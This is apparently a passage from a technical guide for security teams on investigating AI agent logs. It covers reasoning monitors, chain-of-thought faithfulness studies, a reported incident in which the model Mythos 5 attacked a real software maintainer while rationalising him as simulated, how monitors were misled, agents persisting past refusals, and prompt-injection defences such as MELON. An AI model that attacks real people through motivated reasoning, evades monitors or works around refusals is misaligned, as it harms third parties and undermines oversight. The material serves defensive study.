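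Researchers sometimes get a model's full reasoning instead of a summary. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the full reasoning of every model they analysed. They ran two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, 500 times each with summarised reasoning and used those runs only to measure behaviour. To analyse the reasoning, they ran each model another 100 times with the full text. A security team that has only summaries should not assume that findings from such studies apply to its own logs.

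Each log entry should record which kind of text it contains, such as raw reasoning or a summary. Otherwise, when a summary leaves out a doubt, an analyst may wrongly infer that the agent had none.

### Signals worth searching for

The following lines are invented, and each becomes informative when an analyst compares it with something else in the record.

| Signal | Reasoning text | Other evidence |
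|---|---|---|
| An instruction the user never gave | "The user wants the customer list sent to the auditor." | Maria asked only for a reply to ticket 4417 |
| A goal that changes without a new request | "First I need administrator rights on the billing system." | The goal four steps earlier was to find the refund policy, and Maria has sent nothing since |
| A misread error | "The billing server is down." | The tool returned "refund exceeds your limit" |
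| The same plan after a failure | "I'll resend the refund with the same details." | The last three attempts returned "invalid date format" |
| A stated action that differs from the tool call | "I'll look up her invoice." | The agent called the tool that deletes invoices |

All five can have harmless explanations. The instruction about the auditor might come from the company's own prompt or from a note in the agent's memory, so an analyst has to check those before suspecting the ticket. A new goal may be a necessary step towards the old one. A summary that covers several steps may seem to contradict a tool call when the full text would not.

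Simple software can find some of these signals. It can count how often an agent repeats a call with identical arguments after the same error, or check whether a step described as a lookup used a tool that changes data. Recognising that an instruction has no source is harder, because it requires interpreting both the user's request and everything the agent has read since. Repeated plans and misread errors also help diagnose why an agent keeps failing.

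### Scoring the text with a second model

A company can have a second language model, often called a judge or monitor, review the user's request and the agent's reasoning and tool calls from each run. The judge's answers tend to be easier to check when the questions are narrow than when it is asked whether the run looks suspicious. For example, the judge might have to identify whether the agent followed an instruction that the user did not give, quote the line that shows it and name the instruction's source. An analyst can then look up the quoted line in seconds. The judge also scores each run, and scores above a chosen threshold raise an alert.

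To measure the judge's errors, people label a set of runs without seeing the judge's scores. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) multiplies recall by the true negative rate, the share of good runs that the judge passes. A judge that flags 80% of bad runs and passes 90% of good ones scores 0.72, while a judge that flags everything scores zero because it passes no good runs. The product is convenient for comparing models, but it does not reflect how rare bad runs are, so a SOC still needs to know the precision.

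Labelled tests may not resemble a company's own runs. The company can estimate what the judge misses in practice by having people read a random sample of the runs the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 10,000 runs, and 60 of those are bad. People read 500 of the other 9,900 and find two more bad runs, which suggests that the judge missed about 40 and that its recall is about 60%. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 140, which puts recall between 30% and 92%.

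The judge is also a model that can change. Li and colleagues list fragile prompts and updates to the judge among the risks to Uber's ADR. Uber therefore keeps the model and prompt at fixed versions and reruns the detector on two sets of test cases before changing either. A company that skips this step might mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) may describe the largest published use of a judge on agent records. Anthropic was looking for tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater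 severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is mildly reassuring. A review that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and known incidents may be easier to find than unknown ones. The judge also can't flag runs it isn't given. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group of runs with internet access, including the run that contained the fourth incident.

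### Evidence that reasoning helps

The simplest way to test the value of reasoning text is to run the same judge twice, once with the text and once with only the agent's actions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), using a model in training that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The judge caught about 60% of the cheating from the actions alone and about 95% when it also had the reasoning. The model often stated openly that it intended to cheat, which is easier to detect than a harmful action for which the model has a respectable reason.

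Later in 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning was a promising but fragile safety method. On hard tasks, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so information that matters to its actions is likely to appear there. On easier tasks, it may not need to write that information down, and future training methods could weaken the connection between the written reasoning and the model's actions. This was a position paper by researchers from several organisations, and it did not establish how well the method worked on the models of the time.

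A model's reasoning can omit something that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and selected the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The questions were short and involved no tool calls, and both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current agent.

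*Monitoring Monitorability* tested this more broadly in December 2025, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Guan and colleagues found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly" monitorable, and judges generally did better when models wrote longer reasoning. Reading the reasoning also worked better than reading the actions alone. This is more useful to a SOC than the hint experiments, because an analyst needs text that helps predict bad behaviour but doesn't need a complete account of every influence.

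These studies mostly examined whether a model's text reveals misbehaviour or omits it. In 2026, researchers had to deal with reasoning that mentioned a harmful action and justified it with a bad argument.

### Mythos 5 and its "simulated" targets

During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated whether this was a reasonable mistake.

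The researchers returned to the point just before the agent submitted the code. When a run becomes too long for a model to process at once, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. The original summary had misleadingly described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these with neutral terms, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

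The researchers used each version of the summary in two ways. In some trials, the model resumed the task while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its tool calls. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition had much more effect than the clarifications alone, although with 25 runs the true rate of continuing could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

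Other models behaved similarly, if less consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the other six models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The same model with the same information gave a sensible answer in one setting and took the harmful action in the other. This gives investigators a good reason not to treat an agent's later explanation as a record of what happened. If a SOC tests an agent by asking whether it would send customer records to a stranger, the answer may be a poor guide to what the agent does at step 40 of a difficult task.

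Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in their full working text. A search for signs of concern would therefore have missed the other 43% to 89%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked models whether the maintainer was real and checked their answers for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human developers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

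All the invalid arguments led to the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. Some of the one-sidedness is expected because the maintainer was real, and valid arguments are easier to find for a true conclusion. Stronger evidence for the researchers' interpretation is that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence about training is indirect.

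In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it said he was simulated more often as the task went on. An agent's explanation at the end of a long run may therefore differ from its explanation at the start, even without new evidence.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5. It points out that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. The results therefore do not show how often a deployed agent with those safeguards would behave this way.

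Anthropic also replayed the incident from a point before the attack. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 13% when the researchers edited Mythos 5's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people.

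Warnings had little effect once the attack was under way. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic called this tendency to continue "momentum" and attributed it to the model's progress notes, where it had described its chosen approach as already validated. AISI added its clarifications when the agent was about to submit the code. That is probably closer to this later stage, which may explain why the clarifications had so little effect.

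Both studies suggest that a SOC should store compaction summaries and other notes that an agent writes for itself. A mistaken guess at step 10 can appear in the notes as a fact and influence every step after that. An analyst who has only the later reasoning would find the false premise but not where it came from.

### When a judge accepts the agent's account

A judge that reads an agent's reasoning may be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues relay Anthropic's own finding that, in one of its four earlier incidents, its offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning justified its actions. The offline monitor reviews runs after they finish. Anthropic described the general problem in the four incidents as "biased reasoning", meaning that models disregarded or misinterpreted evidence that they were on the real internet.

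Anthropic was more confident about the AISI incident, saying its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express. The two assessments are compatible because they concern different incidents and possibly different monitoring systems. But both are the company's judgements about what its monitors would have done, so they are weaker evidence than a test on new runs.

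A SOC can tell more easily than AISI when an agent wrongly claims that something is simulated. Some targets in a cybersecurity exercise really are simulated, so a judge may find it hard to tell whether such a claim is wrong. But a support agent in production deals with real customers and accounts. If it calls Ms Okafor a test persona in its reasoning, the statement is false and should raise an alert whatever the agent does next. A search for such statements would probably find some. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 0.76% of the traffic from the company's internal use of its agents contained signs that the model thought it was in a simulation.

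The judge should also be able to check other justifications against evidence from outside the reasoning log. If the agent writes in its reasoning that Maria approved a refund, the judge should have access to Maria's messages or the approval system. A judge with access only to what the agent wrote has little basis for rejecting a plausible false claim.

### What the reasoning added

AISI's second experiment shows why a SOC should still collect the text. AISI placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with an outside party that the model was not supposed to attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver a malicious payload to the outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

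A log of actions would make GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe on this measure, but their reasoning differed. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models that hold back for practical reasons might attack more often where attacking is easier. They describe the classification of reasons as indicative, because many transcripts contained both kinds of reason and some were hard to interpret.

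For example, the support agent's log might read "I can't send a £4,900 refund without approval" or "the £4,900 refund failed, and I have no other account to try". The agent doesn't issue the refund in either run, but the second log should worry the security team, especially if the agent is about to get access to more accounts.

The text was a less reliable guide to whether a model recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it respects its limits. When the researchers later asked about the purpose of the exercise, it identified the exercise as such a test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so they do not prove that the model had considered the possibility during the runs. Newer Anthropic models mentioned the possibility much more often, and the researchers could not tell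 whether those models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test.

In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, the model's output described its tool results as fabricated. That was true in AISI's simulator, and it makes Astra's 32% attack rate hard to apply to real systems.

### Confidence depends on the model

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. If developers reward or penalise a model for what its reasoning contains, it may learn to write acceptable text without behaving any better. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally did this kind of training in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for reasoning text.) Redwood counts this as at least the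 second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic and argues that it significantly reduces confidence in the model's reasoning, although the accident alone does not show that any particular log is misleading.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. A judge tested on one model may therefore not work as well on its successor, so a SOC should repeat the test whenever the agent's model changes.

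### How much weight to give the text

An investigator may find that the reasoning agrees with the agent's actions, contradicts them or is missing.

Unremarkable reasoning is weak evidence that a run was harmless. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of being harmful, and reasoning looks unremarkable in 95% of harmless runs and 60% of harmful ones. If an analyst reads the reasoning and finds nothing wrong, the chance of harm falls only to about 7%. If she finds something suspicious, it rises to 47%. The percentages are assumptions, but this imbalance will appear whenever a large share of harmful runs come with ordinary-looking reasoning, as they did in AISI's replays.

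Consistent reasoning is still useful as a list of claims to check. If the agent wrote that Ms Okafor had been charged twice and that the policy allowed a refund, the analyst can look at her bill and the policy. If these confirm both claims, the analyst has a good explanation for the refund. The agent's confidence adds almost no evidence, since Mythos 5 could also sound certain about its targets.

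When the reasoning and the tool call disagree, the tool call and the receiving system's own log are better evidence of what the agent did. If the reasoning describes looking up an invoice but the billing system recorded a deletion, the invoice was deleted. The contradiction deserves investigation, but it doesn't establish that the agent was deceptive. The analyst should first rule out a poor summary, a misleading tool name and a logging error that paired the reasoning with the wrong step.

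A statement of harmful intent deserves attention even if no harmful action followed. Models can consider options and reject them, so the analyst should read on to see why the agent stopped. In AISI's replays, some agents dropped a plan to attack one party after reasoning about the harm, but then attacked the maintainer.

An analyst can conclude very little from missing reasoning until she knows why it is missing. The provider may not supply it, a developer may have left the setting off, or the model may not have written any for a simple step. If every run of the agent lacks reasoning, its absence from one run is not evidence about that run. If the text is present for 9,999 runs and absent from the one in which the agent emailed out customer records, the analyst should check the sequence numbers and find out who could have altered the log. Meanwhile, she can investigate the run through the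 agent's tool calls, the content it read and the records of the systems it used.

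## Repeated failures: malfunction, incomplete training or manipulation

An analyst who has the tool calls, the content the agent read and some reasoning text still has to work out the cause. This is hard for repeated failures because a malfunction, incomplete training, manipulation and unauthorised persistence can all produce the same alert. Suppose the SOC learns that the support agent has tried and failed to export a customer file 40 times in ten minutes.

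### Four explanations for 40 failed exports

The most mundane explanation is that Maria did ask for the file, but the agent's credential for the customer database expired overnight, so every export returns "authentication failed". A changed tool has much the same effect. If the database's supplier renames a required field, the agent's requests fail even though nobody has changed the agent.

The expired credential explains why the export failed, but not why the agent tried 40 times. The repetition may come from the software around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes infinite agentic loops, in which a program keeps feeding results back to the model and triggering costly actions without an effective limit. For example, the code of a project called Bisheng keeps calling the model as long as the model requests another web search. A limit of five attempts would have stopped the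 support agent after its fifth failure and left the analyst a much shorter log.

Incomplete training can explain both the failure and the repetition. Perhaps the export tool requires dates in the form 2026-10-07, and the model sends 7/10/26. The tool returns an error message that includes the correct format, but the model treats it as a server fault and resends the same request. Or the model corrects the date but drops the account number, then restores the account number and gets the date wrong again. *AttackPilot* (2025), a study of agents that attack machine-learning services, found both patterns in an older agent used for comparison. That agent kept passing parameters in a way its tool did not support, despite instructions not to. It also got stuck omitting required values, correcting them and then omitting them again.

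Some models fail to detect that they have finished, and keep reasoning or calling tools after producing their final answer. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls this a termination miss. For example, the support agent's first export may have worked, and its next 40 attempts may all have returned "file already exists".

If the cause is manipulation, Maria may never have asked for the file. A customer's ticket contained a hidden instruction to export the customer list to an outside address, and the export tool blocked each attempt. An attacker may also want the agent to keep repeating the action because this increases the company's bill. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, cites earlier work in which prompt injection succeeded in causing endless action loops more than 80% of the time.

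In an example of unauthorised persistence, a user named Maria asks the agent for a file that the export tool releases only with a manager's approval. The agent requests a smaller file, then another format, then tries a different account, and the tool rejects every attempt.

### What each cause leaves in the log

| Sign | Malfunction | Incomplete training | Manipulation | Unauthorised persistence |
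|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error type | Failed login, timeout, unknown field | Invalid or missing argument | Often a permission error or blocked address | Permission error |
| Arguments between attempts | Usually identical | Identical, or cycling through the same mistakes | May change, but the attacker's target stays | Change in search of another route |
| Source of the target | User's request | User's request | Ticket, web page or stored note | User's request |
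| Other agents | Fail on the same tool | Fail if they use the same model on similar tasks | Fail if they read the same content | Usually stop at the refusal |
| What changed just before | Credential, tool or connection | Model, or kind of task | New outside content or memory | The tool refused a request |
| Reasoning text | Describes the error correctly | Misreads the error or repeats the plan | Mentions an instruction the user never gave | Acknowledges the refusal and looks for a way round it |

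These are tendencies, and several of the signs are ambiguous.

A permission error may mean that the company forbids the action, or that an administrator removed the agent's access by mistake. A deliberate restriction can also look like a fault. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped mid-answer on politically sensitive subjects and returned "unknown error", which an analyst could mistake for a broken connection. Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's provider.

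Telemetry can usually show whether repeated exports with identical arguments come from a stuck model or an automatic retry. If the log has a model call before each export, the model repeated the request, but if it has only one model call before all 40 exports, the software did.

Retries with changed arguments are harder to interpret. A confused model tends to vary the form of its request, such as the date format, while a persistent one tries another route, such as a different account or tool. But a confused model may also try another account, so a single attempt of that kind is weak evidence of persistence.

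If other agents fail too, the obvious explanation is a faulty tool, but the cause could also be a model or policy document that the agents share. A recent change may have coincided with the failures without causing them. The agent's reasoning text is best treated as claims to check.

The source of the target is probably the most useful sign of manipulation. It needs careful interpretation with a support agent, because the agent properly takes account numbers and refund amounts from tickets. Exporting the customer file is suspicious when the whole idea comes from the ticket and neither Maria nor the company's prompt mentions it.

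### Loops that researchers have observed

*Agents of Chaos* describes cases that seem to fit most of these explanations. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and virtual machines. At first, scheduled jobs often failed to run. Upgrading the agents' software on 10 February fixed the problem, which suggests a malfunction.

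Another agent was told to check its email and reply when appropriate, and it answered the same emails repeatedly. It had no rule for when to stop. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and later restricted it to unread emails. A more capable model might have inferred the rule, so the case falls between a configuration fault and incomplete training.

A researcher who did not own the agents deliberately started the longest loop by telling two of them to respond to each other's messages. They continued for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves. In the same experiment, an agent was asked to monitor a file that the monitoring itself would modify. It started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Neither request contained hidden text for an injection filter to detect.

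In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email, but the agent had no tool for doing so. It looked for alternatives and eventually reset its local email setup, after the researcher had twice approved this drastic step. The agent lost access to its mail, while the email remained on the provider's server. The missing tool was a configuration fault, but the agent's workaround caused the damage.

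Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures happen and did not estimate how often. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives a rate for one narrow kind, the repetitive action, which it defines as the same tool call with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. A model the study calls Model F did this in 12.4% of its test runs. Another model tended to return to a plan that had already failed.

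A SOC can apply the three-turn rule to its own logs with a few lines of code. The rule would catch the agent with the expired credential and the one that keeps resending a bad date. It would miss the agent the security team probably most wants to know about, which tries a new route after every refusal.

Outdated information is another common source of repeated failure. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino reviewed 111 studies of agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, they traced most failed moves between computers to an outdated picture of the network, including old credentials and routes that no longer matched. Agents also repeated probes they had already run and accepted plausible output as proof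 that an action had worked.

The support agent could fail in the same way. If it saved an access token in its notes on Monday and an administrator replaced the token on Tuesday, the agent may keep using the old one. A test of the database would find nothing wrong, so the analyst would have to compare the token in the agent's notes with the current one.

The review helps show which kinds of failure to expect, but most of its evidence comes from laboratories and hacking exercises. The reviewers also did not keep their exact search queries or complete records of the studies they excluded, so nobody can fully check how they selected studies. At least one system, Incalmo, did much better than the general pattern. It reached its targets in 37 of 40 test environments, while the strongest alternative reached them in three.

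### Reading the cause from the log

Researchers have produced several lists of the ways agents fail. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview, describes one study that found recurring faults in 120 runs, including repeated actions and failure to use a tool's feedback. Another list, MAST, contains 14 failure modes seen in more than 1,600 runs by groups of agents. These lists help analysts describe failures consistently, but most of the entries describe symptoms rather than causes.

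*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced each error to where it entered the run and compared these origins with the MAST labels to measure how much a symptom reveals about its origin. Each common label had between 4 and 11 different origins. For example, "incorrect verification" could mean that a checking agent had approved an invented fact, repeated an earlier agent's wrong decision or checked the solution to the wrong task. An alert for "repeated tool failure" is likely to be at least as ambiguous about the cause.

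A more ambitious approach is to have a language model find the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. On the longest logs, accuracy for the exact step fell to nearly zero.

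The methods were more useful across many runs. For the one system with enough failures to compare, all three correctly picked the agent responsible for the most failures, though they were often wrong about individual runs. A SOC could use such a method to decide which agent to repair first, but should not rely on it to close an individual case.

Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how a mistake spread. On Who&When, it found the exact step in 52.7% of cases with its best model, but the figure was 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130 steps. A run of 40 failed exports, each preceded by a model call, would be about that long.

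Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure without asking experts. On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the exact step in up to 80.3% of cases but correctly named the type of error in only 34–41%. A single inserted error is probably easier to find than the interacting errors in a real log. The error types also differ from a SOC's four causes, so even the lower figure does not measure how well DeFA would distinguish a malfunction from manipulation.

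A stronger model is not necessarily a better judge of agent failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent improvement with model size when it simply asked models to name the failing step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges based on GPT-6 named a mistake in 46 of 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of 10 successful runs mixed in with them. Ten successful runs are too few for a precise rate, but a judge that finds fault this readily will often blame the agent for a broken tool.

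Benchmark labels can hide malfunctions in the software that runs the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that this software had crashed in 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from a hand-built system. In 25 of these, the software supplied a fallback answer, and the benchmark's labels attribute each failure to an agent. Three experts had read these logs closely, but their labels could not record a fault outside the agents. The labels may still be right, because an agent may have made a real mistake before the crash.

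*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs on a tool-use benchmark and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log can never distinguish a cause from a coincidence. The support agent may have read a strange ticket just before the exports began, but it reads strange tickets every day. To learn whether this one mattered, someone has to rerun the agent without it.

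### Cheap tests first

Replays take time to prepare, and an analyst can often avoid them by testing the tool first. She sends the export request herself, using the agent's credential and a harmless test record. If the request fails with the same error, she does not need to look to the model for an explanation. She still has to ask the tool's owner whether the error is a fault or a deliberate rule, because a company rule against the export would block her request too.

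If her request works, she can compare it with the agent's to find the difference. But one success does not rule out an intermittent fault, so she should send the request at least ten times.

A search of the logs may be enough to check the other agents. If exports failed for every agent that morning, the tool is the likely cause. If they failed only for agents using one credential, the likely cause is that credential. Failures confined to agents on one model suggest that a model update caused them, and failures confined to agents that read ticket 4417 suggest that the ticket did. The search works only if the logs record these details and enough agents attempted an export.

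Next, the analyst can restore an earlier version of the agent and give it the same task in a test environment. If last week's version exports the file and today's does not, something that changed in between at least partly explains the failure. She should restore the model, the prompt, the tool descriptions and the memory one at a time, because restoring all four together would not show which one mattered. The test may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model.

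### Replaying the run

If these tests don't rule out manipulation, the analyst can restore the agent to the point just before it read the ticket, delete the suspicious passage and let the agent continue. If it no longer tries to export the file, the passage probably influenced it.

The replay has to run in isolation, with simulated tools and no live credentials. Otherwise the analyst might complete the export that the company's controls had blocked. She also needs to restore the environment to its state before the agent's attempts. If those attempts locked the database account, a replay that starts with the account still locked will fail for a new reason.

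One replay proves little, because the agent's output varies. Suppose the agent would try to export the file in 60% of runs even without the passage. A single replay without the passage then has a 40% chance of being clean, meaning the agent doesn't try to export the file, and the analyst might wrongly blame the passage. The chance of five clean replays in a row is only about 1%. If the agent would misbehave in 30% of runs, she would need nine clean replays to bring the chance below 5%.

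She also needs to replay the unedited run for comparison. If the agent tries to export the file in 14 of 20 unedited replays but in only one of 20 with the passage removed, she has strong evidence that the passage contributed to the behaviour. If it never tries in the unedited replays, they have failed to reproduce the problem, and removing the passage can't show whether it was the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a further control, replacing the suspect text with harmless text of the same length, because shortening the model's input may itself change its behaviour.

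Even a restored copy that looks perfect can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system and restored them. They used a fixed script in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the script's environment. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases. At a 20% failure rate, they differed in 20 of 24.

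The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved and restored this too, all 24 matched. Before that, the restored copies had always agreed with one another, so an analyst who compared only the replays with one another would have missed the problem. The differences never changed the final outcome, but the experiment doesn't show how much such details matter when a model makes the decisions.

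Some runs cannot be replayed. *Executable Prefix Values* could reconstruct only 70 of 94 recorded runs, because the others had printed values that changed each time. Content may also be missing from the record. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injection that missed 12 attacks in 1,722 test runs. In nine of the 12, the tool result labelled as the source of the attack contained no readable instruction, which the paper attributes at least partly to errors in the test data. A real log can have the same gap if it stores only the first part of a long web page, which is a good reason to keep the full text that an agent reads.

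In long runs, investigators must also work out which passage to remove. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one where it carries it out. The support agent may call the export tool at step 12 because of a ticket it read at step 3. Shah's method changes one step at a time, reruns the agent from that point repeatedly and measures how often the outcome changes. The method found the planted cause in artificial examples, but Shah did not validate it on real agents' failures.

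The cause of a repeated failure may also be in the agent's memory. *AttnTrace* (2025) presents a method for tracing an agent's action back to the text that induced it, including text an attacker has planted in memory. Removing the identified text made the attacks ineffective, which is the kind of evidence an analyst needs to confirm the cause.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar approach to repair failed runs. It replaces one step with a corrected version and reruns everything after it. Where it can't run the later steps, it has a model predict what would have happened. Such a prediction is another interpretation of the log, so an analyst should treat it as a suggestion about what to test.

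Testing for incomplete training comes last because it usually takes the most runs. The analyst can state the task more clearly ("export account 8812, with dates as YYYY-MM-DD, and stop after two failures") or give it to another model. If the original model succeeds with the clearer wording, it needed more guidance. If only another model succeeds, the original one probably lacks the ability. A successful rerun with the same model and wording suggests that something in the earlier history kept the agent stuck.

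That can happen because models are less likely to correct their own claims. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and attributed the same words to a user, a tool or memory. The model's rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the support agent wrongly wrote that the database was down, it may keep acting on that error, even though it would have questioned the same statement from another source.

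### Masked re-execution

Someone must suspect content before they can remove it. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by removing the user's request instead. An agent that was following Maria's request should then act differently, while one that was following an instruction hidden in a ticket may still do the same thing.

Before each tool call, MELON gives a second copy of the model everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. It then compares the tool calls from the two copies and stops the agent if they are similar enough.

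The second copy never receives Maria's request. If hidden text triggered the export, the second copy finds the same text and tries to send the customer list to the same address, so the two calls match. If Maria asked for the export herself, the second copy should have no reason to attempt it.

The second copy has no user task to finish, so it may reach the hidden instruction earlier than the real agent does. MELON therefore stores all the second copy's calls and compares each new call from the real agent with the whole list. It leaves out the text that accompanies the calls. When Zhu and colleagues compared complete responses instead, the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two copies often worded their replies differently while making the same call.

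On AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark that Uber also used to test its detector, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on GPT-4o from 16.06% without a defence to 0.24%. These were standard attacks, and an attacker who knew about MELON might succeed more often.

MELON's extra run roughly doubles the number of model calls. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 68% of its tasks with MELON, compared with 80% without it. MELON raised a false alarm on nine of 97 harmless tasks, or 9.28%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks really are risky.

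This matters for a support agent because its job is to act on what customers write. If Ms Okafor's ticket says "please refund the second charge", the second copy may well try to refund it, and MELON would treat the match as an attack. The false-alarm rate could be far higher than 9%. Masked re-execution would probably be more practical if used only for actions that a customer should never be able to request, such as exporting the customer list.

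MELON also misses some attacks. The researchers examined 66 that escaped it across three models:

- In 48, the attack achieved its aim through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare.
- In ten, the real agent used results it already had, while the second copy fetched them again.
- In four, the real agent invented the information instead of calling a tool.
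- In four, the agent called a tool that did not exist.

The paper's title calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers an extended version that averages the results of many different neutral tasks. With 100 tasks, the calculated chance of an error falls below one in a thousand under the paper's assumptions. The calculation treats the 100 results as independent, but the same model reads the same text each time and could miss the same attack in every task. Running that many tasks would also multiply the computation required.

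A match in masked re-execution is evidence of manipulation, but the absence of a match does not distinguish between the other three causes. For example, the test cannot help an analyst tell an expired credential from a model that misreads dates.

### Weighing the signs together

Most investigations produce several signs of different strength, which an analyst can combine using Bayes' rule. The analyst starts with a probability for each cause, multiplies it by the chance that the cause would produce each sign, and rescales the results to total 100%.

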